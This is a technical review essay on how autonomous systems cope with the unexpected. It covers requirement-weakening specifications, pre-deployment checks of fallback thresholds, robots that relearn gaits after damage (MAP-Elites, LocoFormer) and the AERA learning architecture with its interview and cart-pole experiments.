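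Many researchers prefer the weakest assumptions that still support the guarantees, because the system then works in the widest range of conditions. Georgescu and colleagues instead prefer the strongest assumptions that fit the new observation. They argue that one surprise is little evidence of what else might happen, and that a program that loosens its assumptions too far in one direction may have to give up a guarantee at the next surprise. This seems reasonable, but strong assumptions will also fail more often, and each failure requires another search.

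The mine pump's specification has only three on/off variables, yet the search examined more than 4,500 candidates to repair it. Georgescu and colleagues say the method is too slow to use while a system is running. For now, engineers would have to guess what might go wrong and compute the repairs beforehand, which removes much of the advantage of learning from the unexpected.

### Who decides what may bend

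Chu and Garlan leave this decision to the designers, who set the minimum for each requirement. They also say that their method is a poor fit for safety-critical requirements that must never be weakened, such as collision avoidance in a car. A machine that used the method would therefore need some requirements that the search could weaken within a range and others that it could not change.

Logic cannot sort requirements into these two groups. Georgescu and colleagues show this by replacing the mine pump's terms with letters. One rule requires c to follow a, and the other forbids c from following b. The symbols give no reason to prefer either rule, but the choice is obvious once b is known to be methane and c a pump that could ignite it. They conclude that when a program finds two repairs that keep different guarantees, it should pass both to someone who understands what the terms mean.

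Their result for the mine pump shows the danger of skipping that step. They report that the learned repair keeps all of the original guarantees. But the repaired specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together while the pump is running, and nothing in a mine ensures that. The controller could make the assumption false by switching the pump on when both are present, and then none of its guarantees would apply, including the one about methane. One of the two rules that replace the original methane rule also makes an exception when both dangers are present. A mine engineer would probably reject this repair, even though it scores well on their logical criteria.

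Designers can also make too many requirements fixed. Waymo's confirmation check was in effect a fixed rule, and San Francisco would have been better off if the cars could have limited their waiting time. Fixed rules can also leave a machine with no permissible action. In the underwater trial, the search sometimes found no solution, though in less than 2% of the cycles in which it ran. Chu and Garlan suggest widening the range of acceptable requirements or adding a simple fallback action. The fallback is the better choice if the designers meant their minimum seriously, because a wider range would include behaviour they had already judged unacceptable.

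### Checking the choices in advance

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) argues that engineers should decide before deployment when a system may weaken a goal and when it must abandon the goal and call a person. Others can then audit those decisions, whereas they might learn of a choice made at run time only after it had done harm.

Almohammadi and colleagues' main example is an assistant for elderly people. It keeps a score that rises when a resident answers slowly, refuses help or ignores repeated prompts. Above one threshold the assistant must switch to more protective behaviour, and above a higher one it must hand over to a human caregiver. The engineers set both thresholds and test them in simulation. When Almohammadi and colleagues raised the first threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, two of the design's five safety properties held in only 1% of runs. They found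 this bad setting without putting anyone at risk, which is a good argument for checking early. However, the simulation calculated danger with the same formulas that the assistant uses, so it can't show whether the score would track danger to a real resident.

Engineers can also compare many weakened requirements before choosing one. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) does this for a simulated home robot that helps a person with memory loss, who moves about unpredictably. Combining six speed limits with ten time limits for reaching the person gave 60 possible specifications. For each, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculated the robot's chance of success from its worst starting state, assuming that it always chose the best action.

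The robot could not meet the lowest speed limit and the shortest time limit together. With enough charge in the battery, it had an acceptable chance of success with speed and time limits of 4 and 4, 3 and 5, or 2 and 6. Morse and colleagues preferred the last pair because a slower robot is safer around people. This analysis can also reveal a "cliff edge", where a small change in a limit greatly changes the chance of success. Each check took less than a minute, so engineers could check all 60 combinations in an hour. But the probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the person's movements, and the work grows exponentially as engineers add detail.

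Engineers can check the underwater vehicle's behaviour in advance and still leave some of the choice to the vehicle. If they have established that its behaviour is acceptable at the weakest time limit, 15 seconds, they can let it choose any limit between 5 and 15 seconds without checking each one, because all of these are at least as strict. They do need to test the weakest allowed requirements together, because a long delay and half the normal thrust might each be tolerable alone but dangerous in combination.

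This seems better than setting every response in advance, at least for requirements that contain an adjustable number. It is also some evidence against Nivel and colleagues' use of the word "unaddressable". The vehicle decided at run time how much to weaken its requirements, using a method that people had chosen at design time. But it did so only in simulation, and only for two kinds of problem that its designers had listed.

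### Problems the specification has no term for

The list determines when the vehicle weakens a requirement. Ideally, the program would do so whenever it could no longer guarantee meeting the original. Testing for that continuously would take too much computation, so Chu and Garlan's detector checks for particular events, such as a failed thruster or unusually poor visibility.

A problem outside the list may still show up in something the vehicle measures. A current can push the vehicle off course, and frequent replanning can correct for some of that even though the model has no term for currents. A fishing net around a thruster might look like an ordinary loss of thrust, and the usual response might work. But water leaking slowly into the hull could leave visibility, distance and thrust unchanged until the vehicle failed.

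The corridor robot has the same limitation, because its lower tiers allow more outcomes but describe them in the same terms as the top tier. Ciolek and colleagues found that, as a result, the planning problem has no solution if the robot is already scratched when it sets off. The model has a term for being scratched but none for getting a new scratch, so further damage would not trigger a drop to a lower tier, and the robot would keep pursuing the impossible goal of arriving unscratched. The planner exposes this before the robot moves, and the engineers can fix it by removing the scratch condition from the top tier's goal.

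Georgescu and colleagues' program writes new rules only by recombining terms already in the specification. If a mine's specification doesn't mention carbon monoxide, the program cannot learn a rule about it, however often the gas appears. A system could overcome this limit only by learning new models of its world, as Nivel and colleagues intended AERA to do.

Almohammadi and colleagues instead refer such problems to people. Their design raises a flag when an observation fits none of the outcomes the engineers anticipated, and if this keeps happening, the engineers add the new condition to the model. That could work well for a care assistant, because its makers can update it and a caregiver can take over in the meantime. An underwater vehicle on a long mission may be out of contact when it meets a new condition, and would then have to manage with the terms it already had.

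## A six-legged robot that finds a new way to walk after damage

A robot can sometimes recover from damage that its software does not represent, as long as it can measure how well it is moving. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) demonstrated this with a six-legged robot. The researchers shortened a leg, cut the power to a leg, or removed one or two legs. The robot typically found a new way to walk in about a minute, without diagnosing the damage.

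Robots of the time usually recovered from damage by diagnosing the fault, then following a contingency plan that engineers had written for it. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody wrote a suitable plan. Cully and colleagues instead modeled their approach on injured animals. A dog with a hurt paw can find a comfortable limp without knowing which bone is broken.

### Filling a map with gaits

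The robot has 18 motors and uses a depth camera to estimate how far it has walked. Thirty-six numbers define a gait by setting the size and timing of each leg's movements. Each number can take 21 values, so there are more than 10^47 possible gaits, most of them useless.

Cully and colleagues sorted these gaits by a much shorter description, the share of the time that each foot spends on the ground. They rounded each share to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 types of gait. A search program called MAP-Elites then looked for the fastest gait of each type, using a simulation of the undamaged robot on flat ground:

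1. Generate 400 random gaits, simulate each for five seconds, and record its type and speed.
2. Store a gait if the map has no gait of that type yet, or if it is faster than the stored one.
3. Pick a stored gait at random, copy it and randomly change a few of its numbers.
4. Simulate the copy, apply the rule in step 2, and go back to step 3.

The program tested 40 million gaits this way and kept about 13,000 in the finished map. The computation took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but engineers need to do it only once for each robot design.

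*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a program that finds the best solution of every type, whereas an ordinary optimisation program may return one very good solution. This variety matters after damage, because the fastest gait on six legs may be useless on five. MAP-Elites also finds better gaits by altering ones that already work than it would by generating each one at random. After 20 million simulations, its stored gaits averaged 0.22 metres a second, compared with 0.06 for the best of each type among purely random gaits.

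### Learning from each trial

The speeds in the map are predictions for an intact robot, and damage makes many of them wrong. A trial takes about eight seconds, so testing all 13,000 gaits would take more than a day. The robot instead uses each trial to correct its predictions for similar gaits.

It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives every gait a predicted speed and a measure of uncertainty, on the assumption that similar gaits perform similarly. If P(x) is the map's speed for gait x, the prediction after t trials is

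μₜ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p).

Here m lists the speeds measured in the trials and p lists the speeds the map predicted for the same gaits, so m − p lists the map's errors. The vector k lists the similarity between gait x and each gait already tried. The matrix K holds the similarities among the tried gaits, plus a small allowance for noise, and keeps two nearly identical trials from counting twice. The robot starts from the map's prediction for x and adds a weighted sum of the errors, with more weight on errors for gaits similar to x.

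After a single trial, and ignoring the noise, this reduces to

new prediction = map's prediction + similarity × (measured speed − map's speed for the tried gait).

Similarity is 1 for gaits of the same type and approaches 0 for very different ones. With the settings Cully and colleagues used, it is about 0.75 for two gaits that differ by 25 percentage points in the share of time one foot spends on the ground, and about 0.39 if they differ by 50.

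The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μₜ(x) + 0.05σₜ(x), where σₜ(x) is the uncertainty in the predicted speed μₜ(x). The second term gives a small bonus to gaits whose speeds are more uncertain. The robot stops testing when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed it currently predicts for any gait, or after 20 trials.

Suppose a damaged robot has only four gaits to choose from. Gaits A and B have a similarity of 0.75, C and D have a similarity of 0.5, and any gait in one pair has a similarity of 0 to any gait in the other. The table gives the speeds in metres per second.

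| Gait | Map's prediction | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.08 (measured) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 (measured) | 0.20 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 (measured) |

The robot tries A first and reaches only 0.08, which is 0.32 less than predicted. It therefore lowers its prediction for B by 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.24. B's prediction had been almost as high as A's, but now the robot can skip it. The robot tries C next and falls 0.12 short of the prediction, so it lowers its prediction for D by half of that, to 0.24. The best measured speed is now 0.20, which is less than 90% of 0.24, so the robot continues. It tries D, measures 0.25, and stops because no other gait has a higher predicted speed.

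This procedure needs only the speed of each trial and uses no information about what broke. When the real robot lost its middle left leg, predicted speeds fell across large areas of the map. The good gaits that remained included those that used that leg least, although the software had not identified the leg as missing.

### Speeds and recovery times

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot 40 times in each of six conditions, using eight separately computed maps. They compared its new gaits with a standard hand-designed gait, in which the robot moves three legs at a time. The speeds for the new gaits are medians.

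| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | New gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Any of the four kinds of damage nearly stops the robot when it uses the hand-designed gait. With the map, its speed falls gradually, to about two-thirds of its best after it loses one leg and just over half after it loses two.

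Across the four damaged conditions, the median recovery took eight trials and 66 seconds. The robot usually recovered in less than the two minutes given in the paper's summary, but one run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. The robot reached the limit of 20 trials in only two of the 240 runs.

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it was not designed for five legs, so Cully and colleagues also compared their method with five other search methods. They ran these comparisons in simulation, removing each leg in turn, because so many trials would have worn out the robot. Two of the alternatives use Bayesian optimisation, the general name for the cycle of predicting, testing and updating. Two others use policy gradient, a method that estimates which small changes would improve a gait and then makes them.

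| Method | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choices from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation on the map, without its predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient on the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient without a map | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the improvement comes from the map. A robot that tries stored gaits at random and keeps the fastest does far better than one that uses a sophisticated search method without a map. The robot can adapt quickly after damage because most of the computation was done beforehand, during two weeks of simulation.

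### A robot arm and the limits of the map

The same method worked on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin 10 cm wide. Its map stored more than 11,000 gripper positions, each with a set of joint angles for reaching it. Cully and colleagues tested the arm with 14 faults, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees or one that was always 45 degrees off, and ran the whole procedure 15 times for each.

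With 12 of the faults, the gripper came within 5 cm of the bin's centre every time, and the median number of attempts was below 11. With the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. The arm could still reach the bin, but the joint angles it needed were not in the map. Cully and colleagues attribute this to their simple description of the arm's behaviour, which recorded only where the gripper ended up.

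At design time, people had therefore built the simulator, chosen how to sort the gaits, made forward speed the score, and set the drop in performance that starts a search. They also assumed that some stored gait would still work. Some of these choices mattered less than one might expect. In simulation, the method still worked when a computer sorted the gaits by six descriptions picked at random from a list of 63. A robot with a missing leg could also use its flat-ground map on slopes of up to 10 degrees, though it did worse on steeper ones.

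The robot's recovery is better evidence against the "unaddressable" claim than Remote Agent or the underwater vehicle, because the engineers gave the robot no list of faults. The map also shows a gap in Nivel and colleagues' argument against writing all of a machine's code in advance, because a stored response can suit a situation nobody foresaw. With 13,000 varied gaits, there is a fair chance that one hardly uses whichever leg breaks.

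But the robot has only one goal, so it never has to choose between goals, and it gives up only speed. It must also be able to fail some trials without serious harm. A slow walking robot can fall over while trying eight gaits, but an airliner that has lost its speed readings cannot safely experiment this way.

### Robots that model their own bodies

An earlier robot recovered by working out its own shape. Engineers at Cornell University built it in 2006, with four legs, eight motors and two tilt sensors. It began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then produced 15 models of the body that might explain the readings and searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because its result would best show which models were wrong. After 16 movements, the program used the best model to design a gait.

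The engineers then removed part of one leg, leaving it 9.7 cm long. The program started again from its best model and estimated the new length with an average error of 2.2 cm when it chose informative movements as tests. With the same number of movements chosen at random, the average error was about 5 cm.

A model of the body can help with tasks that nobody scored in advance, whereas a map of walking gaits is useful mainly for walking. But the Cornell program ran nearly 300,000 simulations after the damage, while Cully's robot needs only about 15,000 arithmetic operations between trials. After damage, the Cornell program could change only the limb lengths in its model, so its search still covered only one kind of fault. Engineers could combine the two methods by using a robot's own model of its body as the simulator for building its map, as Cully and colleagues note.

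Self-models have since become easier to learn and more accurate. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a robot with 12 joints that learned to predict its own movements from a single camera on its body, without being given a description of its shape. The robot could detect damaged parts and adapt. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) presents a model that explicitly gives the position and direction of each joint's axis. The model predicted where the end of a real arm would be with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the arm's standard model. This test did not cover recovery from damage.

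*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a more direct successor to both robots. When a six-legged robot is missing one or two legs, its program searches for new gaits using a fast mathematical model of the robot's body. The program does not yet handle partly damaged legs.

### Recovery within seconds

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network in simulation, scoring it on how well the robot moves as commanded. The trained network turns sensor readings into joint movements many times a second, so the robot can adjust to damage as it walks instead of stopping to run separate trials.

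The results most relevant to unforeseen damage come from the company Skild AI. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one network on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. A network controlling so many bodies cannot rely on one way of walking, and must use its recent experience to infer what its current body can do. The network therefore has a memory of many seconds, whereas most earlier ones used a few tenths of a second.

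Liu and colleagues then used the network on real robots. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within 2–3 seconds. When they cut off all four of its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for 7–8 seconds (a caption in the paper gives tens of seconds), then began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. The network had not been trained on either kind of damage. A two-legged version with no ankle motors fell at first, but the network kept the failed attempts in memory, and the robot walked steadily on the third try. Researchers set learning programs a similar problem when they reverse the controls.

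This is much faster than the 66 seconds Cully's robot took, although the robots and the damage were different. The method is less thoroughly tested, because Liu and colleagues present individual demonstrations with no success rates, whereas Cully and colleagues repeated each condition 40 times. Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a network for one robot. People still designed the family of robots used in training, which the paper lists as a limitation.

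Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) changed the body as well as the software in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*. Their robots have up to five modules, each with its own motor, battery and sensors, and a single module can roll by itself. *PNAS* published the work on 6 March 2026, according to Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*.

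They trained one network on a four-limbed robot in four states: intact, missing one limb, missing both hind limbs, and reduced to a single module. The network received no input indicating which state the robot was in. They then removed one hind limb, both hind limbs, or all but one module from the real robot, and in each case it travelled further than it did with its original software. The new network did not slow the intact robot, which moved at 105.3% of its original speed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

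The robot had lost the same sorts of parts in training, so the three amputations that Yu and colleagues describe as previously unseen were new mainly in where along the module they made the cut. LocoFormer's test of this kind was harder. Yu and colleagues explain that the robots cannot yet attach modules by themselves, although Northwestern University wrote in a press release, *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), that broken parts "rejoin the team". The network also ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi, so losing the connection could stop all the modules at once. Yu and colleagues think the network is small enough to run on board.

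Two further projects in 2026 prepared robots for particular faults. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) worked with a 68 kg four-legged robot, which is too heavy to save itself with the quick steps that small robots use. During training in simulation, a random joint lost power at a random moment. The robot's control network learned to infer the fault from the three most recent sets of joint and balance readings, and to change the rhythm of the robot's steps. Adding one past set of readings to the current one gave most of the benefit, presumably because it shows whether a joint is responding to commands. In simulation, the robot kept going on stairs and 13-degree slopes. The real robot was tested only on flat ground, where it kept walking after a rear knee lost power.

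*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) returns to diagnosing the damage. One network identifies which legs have failed and switches control to a specialist network trained for that fault. A real robot crossed rocks on three legs and dragged itself over flat ground with both hind legs switched off. In simulation, the specialists scored higher than a single network trained on all the faults, especially when both hind legs failed. Specialists with 32 units in each layer did about as well as a single network with 128, which would help on a spacecraft with a small computer. But each new fault needs its own specialist and its own share of the training, about 4,000 simulated robots in these experiments.

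Turrisi and colleagues let a network find their robot's movements, but they also ranked beforehand what the robot should give up, much as Voyager's engineers ranked its instruments. The training score normally rewards keeping the body at a set height. With one failed leg, it also rewards shifting the robot's weight over the other three. With two, it stops rewarding height, so the robot can drag its body along the ground.

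Neither these robots nor LocoFormer can decide whether to walk. In the test on the rocks, a person steered with a joystick and the robot only had to follow the commands. A robot with two disabled legs might serve its mission better by staying put and saving its battery, but its software can't compare that option with moving.

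## AERA, a program meant to learn its tasks from a small starting set of instructions

Nivel and colleagues proposed AERA in 2013 to address their own criticism of ordinary engineering. It is a design for programs that are meant to pursue several goals at once and work out from experience which of them they can still achieve with the time and computing power they have.

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which roughly means the program produces its own parts, acts on its own goals and can inspect its own workings. Its developers meant it to control machines such as cars, robots and power grids, but tested it with a prototype called S1 that learned to hold a conversation.

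### Wang's premise

AERA's design starts from the definition of intelligence proposed by Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. A machine that knew everything relevant and had unlimited time would have nothing to learn and no need to choose what to think about first. Real machines always lack some knowledge and time, so Wang treats these shortages as normal.

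Most engineers plan for shortages by designing degraded modes separate from the normal one, as on Voyager and the A330. A machine built on Wang's premise has no separate degraded mode. It is always choosing what to leave undone, and it leaves more undone when its resources shrink. As a result, nobody can expect such a machine to act optimally, a drawback that Nivel and colleagues accept.

Wang's own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), records how much evidence supports each statement and can revise any statement, because new information keeps arriving and may contradict the old. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) contrasts this with an ideal system that has all the knowledge and computing power it needs. For that system, a statement is true if it follows from its knowledge and false otherwise. AERA, like NARS, allows for uncertainty and change. It gives each fact a likelihood between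 0 and 1 and a period during which the program takes it to hold.

### Small models of cause and effect

The programmers give AERA a "seed" containing a few top-level goals, the commands it can send to its body, the kinds of data its sensors produce and a few starting models. Some of these goals, such as "keep operating successfully", cannot be observed directly, so the programmers add models that connect them to something the program can detect, such as a reward from its owner. The program is meant to learn nearly everything else, and a working system could have thousands of learned models.

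Each model links one cause to one effect. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review by outside researchers, describes an example from a lecture by Nivel, in which a command to move a robot's gripper leads to a new gripper position a moment later. AERA can use this model forwards to predict the position a command will produce, or backwards to find the command that would produce a given position. The output of one model can be the input of the next, so AERA can combine small models into long predictions and plans.

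AERA learns when something surprises it, either because a prediction fails or because it reaches a goal without having predicted that it would. A learning routine then looks through recent inputs, removes those that existing models already explain, and turns the rest into candidate causes. This is guesswork based on the rule that "time precedence indicates causality", and many of the guesses will be wrong. AERA finds the good ones by letting them make predictions and scoring the results:

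reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1).

A model that has been right 2 times out of 2 scores 0.67, and one that has been right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.89. The "+ 1" keeps new models from outranking established ones too soon. If a model's reliability falls below one threshold, AERA stops using its predictions but keeps checking them, in case the model becomes useful again. Below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

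This could make an experienced program slow to detect that the world has changed. A model that has been right 1,000 times in a row must fail about 1,000 times before its reliability drops below half. Nivel and colleagues therefore have the program treat a model as if it had a shorter record when deciding when to silence or restore it.

AERA also learns which details it can ignore. In one of the group's examples, a program must learn which buses go to Reykjavik University. It sees two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, while yellow buses numbered 14 and 15 do not. It can learn that the plate is irrelevant and the line number matters. The simpler model is more useful and takes less computing time because the program has fewer details to match.

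In principle, AERA could learn about damage in the same way. Its motors and other devices report both the commands they received and what they actually did. If a worn motor moved only half as far as commanded, the program could learn a new model of the motor without being given a list of possible faults. But the 2013 version could learn only simple linear relationships and could not easily discover hidden causes.

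### Ranking the work

AERA divides its work into small jobs, such as applying one model to one new fact. Jobs for predicting, planning and learning go on the same list, and the computer always runs the job with the highest priority. Planning and predicting have to run in parallel because a plan needs up-to-date predictions, and the program's current goals determine which predictions are worth making.

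To set priorities, AERA first calculates how urgent each item is from the time left before its deadline:

urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left for any item + U).

U is a small constant that keeps the least urgent item from scoring zero. AERA then estimates the likelihood that a prediction will come true or that it will reach a goal, by multiplying the reliabilities of all the models in the chain. The expected value of the item is

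expected value = urgency × likelihood.

AERA also adjusts the likelihood of a goal if the desired result will probably come about anyway. It sets the priority of a prediction job by multiplying the expected value of the job's input by a score for how useful the model is to the program's current goals. It prioritizes planning jobs by a similar rule.

Suppose a delivery robot has three goals, and the longest time left plus U comes to 100 seconds.

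| Goal | Time left | Urgency | Likelihood | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get out of the way of a lorry | 5 s | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Pick up a dropped parcel | 20 s | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Get back to the charger | 60 s | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

AERA puts the parcel first, although any person would put the lorry first. The formula has no separate term for how much a goal matters, because Nivel and colleagues define value as how achievable the system's goals are. The programmers can correct the order by setting a low starting value for the top-level goal that the parcel serves. AERA works out urgency and likelihood for itself, but people have to tell it at design time what is most important.

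AERA updates priorities frequently. If computing time runs short, jobs near the bottom of the list wait until they become irrelevant, and AERA cancels them. If it has time to spare, it explores less valuable ideas, which may teach it something that saves time later. (The published formula would give an expired goal the highest possible urgency, although Nivel and colleagues write that its urgency falls to zero. Presumably the program itself follows the text.)

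The program also uses expected value to settle conflicts. If there is time, it simulates the consequences of a subgoal before committing to it. AERA cancels a subgoal that would make a more valuable goal fail. If two subgoals would achieve the same thing, it keeps the more valuable one.

This ranking could go wrong when the program is badly overloaded. AERA may cancel the job that would have shown that a prediction came true. If it has no evidence either way by the deadline, it counts the prediction as a failure, which lowers the reliability of a model that was right. AERA attaches some doubt to its conclusion that the event never happened, but a shortage of computing time could still damage the program's knowledge as well as slow it down.

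AERA's behaviour depends on its experience, so it may respond differently to the same situation at different times. Nivel and colleagues limit it to missions that do not require strictly repeatable behaviour, which probably rules out an airliner's flight-control computers.

### Measures for overload

AERA keeps records of its own performance, including how late its timed jobs run, what share of jobs it cancels and how valuable the cancelled jobs were. If these figures show that it has too much to do, the program, or a second copy of AERA supervising it, can take any of four measures:

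- It can raise the minimum likelihood that a goal or prediction needs before AERA will process it, which shortens the chains of reasoning.
- It can raise the reliability thresholds, so that fewer models are active.
- It can delete models that AERA has not used recently.
- It can lower the priority of some top-level goals, which delays or cancels the subgoals that serve them.

The first three measures save computing time without changing the mission, while the fourth gives up part of it. This is graceful degradation in the full sense, because the machine would detect a shortage and reduce its goals to fit.

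Deleting unused models is risky because a machine has usually gone longest without using its knowledge about emergencies. A spacecraft that cleared its memory this way might delete its models of stuck thrusters while keeping those for routine photographs.

Nivel and colleagues say they had built this self-monitoring and it worked, but they did not use it in S1. The experiments therefore tested AERA's learning and its ordinary ranking of jobs, but none of these four responses to overload.

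### Learning to conduct an interview

In both experiments, S1 observed two people talking in a kind of video call. Each saw the other as an animated figure behind a table with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software recognised their words and analysed their tone of voice. One person interviewed the other, and S1 had to learn both roles well enough to replace either person. Both people were developers of the system, and they had no script but kept to an agreed set of behaviours.

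The first experiment used cubes and spheres in two colours. The interviewer gave instructions such as "take the blue cube" and "put it there" while pointing, and said "thank you" when the other person had finished. S1's seed contained commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, along with goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which the programmers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question.

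S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, and then made no errors in either role. It learned that it has to grab an object before moving it, and that it can also get an object moved by asking the other person. S1 used its own priorities to work out what the word "it" referred to, because the word usually meant the object involved in S1's most valuable current goals.

The second experiment was an interview about recycling. The objects included an aluminium can, a glass bottle and a newspaper, and the people used a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 received no grammar or list of allowed sentences. It watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, and again made no errors afterwards. It asked and answered questions in well-formed sentences, pointed at the right objects and took turns properly, though slightly more slowly than the people did.

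| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving blocks on request | Interview about recycling |
| Time S1 spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns it watched | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 made no errors in the second experiment, but its recorded conversations lasted only tens of minutes each. At 400 turns an hour, the rate during its training, half an hour would contain about 200 turns. Zero errors in 200 turns is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 1.5%. S1 also talked to the same two developers it had learned from, so the experiment did not test how well it would do with strangers. Nivel and colleagues think its skills would carry over, because the developers were not trained actors and never repeated their movements exactly.

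In a further test, which comes closer to degradation, the group put a time limit on the interview and let S1 watch the interviewer interrupt when the limit was near. S1 then took over as interviewer, and the other person deliberately gave longer answers than usual to the first questions, which S1 had never seen happen. S1 predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted, giving up part of an answer to finish the interview. It had learned to interrupt by watching the interviewer, but it decided for itself when to do so.

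This is a small example of a program protecting its main goal when interview time was short, but S1 still had its full computing power, memory, sensors and body. Testing the charge about graceful degradation would require taking some of these away during an interview and checking whether S1 lost minor skills, such as pointing, before it lost the ability to answer. Nivel and colleagues did not report such a test, or how many jobs S1 cancelled while it talked.

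### Reversing the controls

A later study from Thórisson's laboratory, *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021), tested how learning programs handle a sudden, unfamiliar change. The programs did a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right 50 times a second. An attempt ended if the pole tilted more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre.

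The experimenters considered the task learned when a program lasted an average of 195 steps, or 3.9 seconds, across 100 consecutive attempts. They then reversed the controls, so that the command for left pushed the cart right. Once the program had learned the reversed task, they restored the original controls.

They compared five learners. Four used reinforcement learning, and the fifth was OpenNARS for Applications, or ONA, a practical version of Wang's NARS.

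| Learner | How it works | After the controls changed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Scores each action in each situation | Relearned faster after each change |
| Double deep Q-network | Estimates such scores with neural networks | Relearned faster after each change |
| Policy gradient | Adjusts its way of choosing actions directly | Took much longer to relearn than to learn the first time |
| Actor-critic | Learns how to choose and how good its situation is | Took much longer to relearn than to learn the first time |
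| ONA | Reasons from evidence, following Wang's principles | Performed about as well at the end as at the start |

All five learners collapsed when the controls were first reversed, so none degraded gracefully, but they recovered differently. Eberding and colleagues emphasise in their summary that only ONA regained its original performance when the original controls returned, which they take as a sign that it had kept its earlier knowledge. But they report in their discussion that the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network met the success rule sooner after each change. Both statements can be true if "performance" means how well a learner does and the second result refers to how soon it succeeds, but then the study has no clear winner.

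The comparison was also uneven. ONA had only five runs, compared with 30 for most of the others, although its behaviour varied little between runs. It also had a third option, which was not to push the cart. The experimenters divided each of its measurements of the cart and pole into four hand-picked ranges, which gave it some of their knowledge of the problem. The Q-learner had a similar advantage.

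In one variation, the experimenters gave the learners a signal showing whether the controls were reversed. This helped the double deep Q-network, the actor-critic and ONA, but the Q-learner and the policy-gradient learner never mastered the task. In another test, the longer the actor-critic practised with reversed controls, the worse it did when the original ones returned, because it had more to unlearn.

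Eberding and colleagues argue that a better learner would predict the pole's movement as well as its own reward. It could then recognise that the pole was moving the wrong way but nothing else had changed, and reuse what it knew. They also expected that if models that had long been reliable all failed suddenly, AERA would infer that the situation had changed, put them aside and reload them when the old situation returned. They did not test AERA, but described doing so as the next phase of their research.

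### The case against AERA

The tasks were narrow. Moving five blocks and discussing six objects with a vocabulary of 100 words is much simpler than running a power grid, and the increase from 2.5 minutes to 20 hours of watching suggests that learning time may rise steeply as tasks get harder. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of possible sentences. They chose an interview because it involves speech, gesture and events on several time scales at once, and they point out that AERA's way of storing knowledge is not specific to interviews. They also concede that they had not yet shown the design can scale up. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Thórisson said it was "completely unclear" whether the design could reach human-level intelligence.

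Few outsiders seem to have tested the program. The cart-pole study and Rorbeck's master's thesis on how well AERA and NARS could explain their own behaviour both came from Reykjavik University. Other researchers have mostly described AERA or borrowed from it. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a proposal for a different self-rewriting program, shares AERA's idea of rules that predict events and improve themselves. It does not use some of AERA's methods for representing, running and learning rules, partly because they do not always fit its own mathematics.

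The most damaging objection is that large trained neural networks have since made far more progress. A current language model can discuss recycling with a stranger, using a vocabulary many times larger than S1's, though it learned from vastly more text. In 2014, Thórisson dismissed the view that AI would reach general intelligence by steadily improving existing methods. In a comparison that has aged badly, he likened its supporters to cartoon cows who practise pole vaulting and think they will soon be ready for the moon. He argued that researchers are searching blindly without a theory of what intelligence requires.

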